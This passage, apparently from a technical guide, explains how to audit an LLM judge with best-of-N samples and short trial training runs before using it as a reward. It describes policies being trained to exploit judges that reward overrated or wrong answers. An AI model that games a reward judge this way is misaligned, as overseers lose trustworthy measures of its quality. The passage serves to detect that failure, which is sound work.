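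A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. If quality falls between N = 16 and N = 64, training against the same judge will probably reward the same overrated answers. If quality is still rising at N = 64, the judge may still fail on answers that 64 samples rarely include. A judge that works well for best-of-N selection also may not work well as a training reward, as the PPO results in the RewardBench 2 experiments showed.

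The team can use the labelled candidates from a best-of-N audit to check how often the judge ranks a correct answer first on prompts where only one or two candidates are correct. A single reward moves the policy most on those prompts. The team can also measure the spread of scores within each prompt and count the correct answers that the judge rejects in each subject.

After that, the most direct test is a short trial run with fresh labels. In Wang's study, acceptance of wrong answers had typically risen by that 30% within 13 to 49 steps, depending on the combination. A 50-step trial would have revealed most of the failures if someone had labelled new answers along the way. With 100 labels at each check, the margin of error on accuracy is up to 10 points, which is small enough to detect a judge that accepts 91% of answers when 25% are right.
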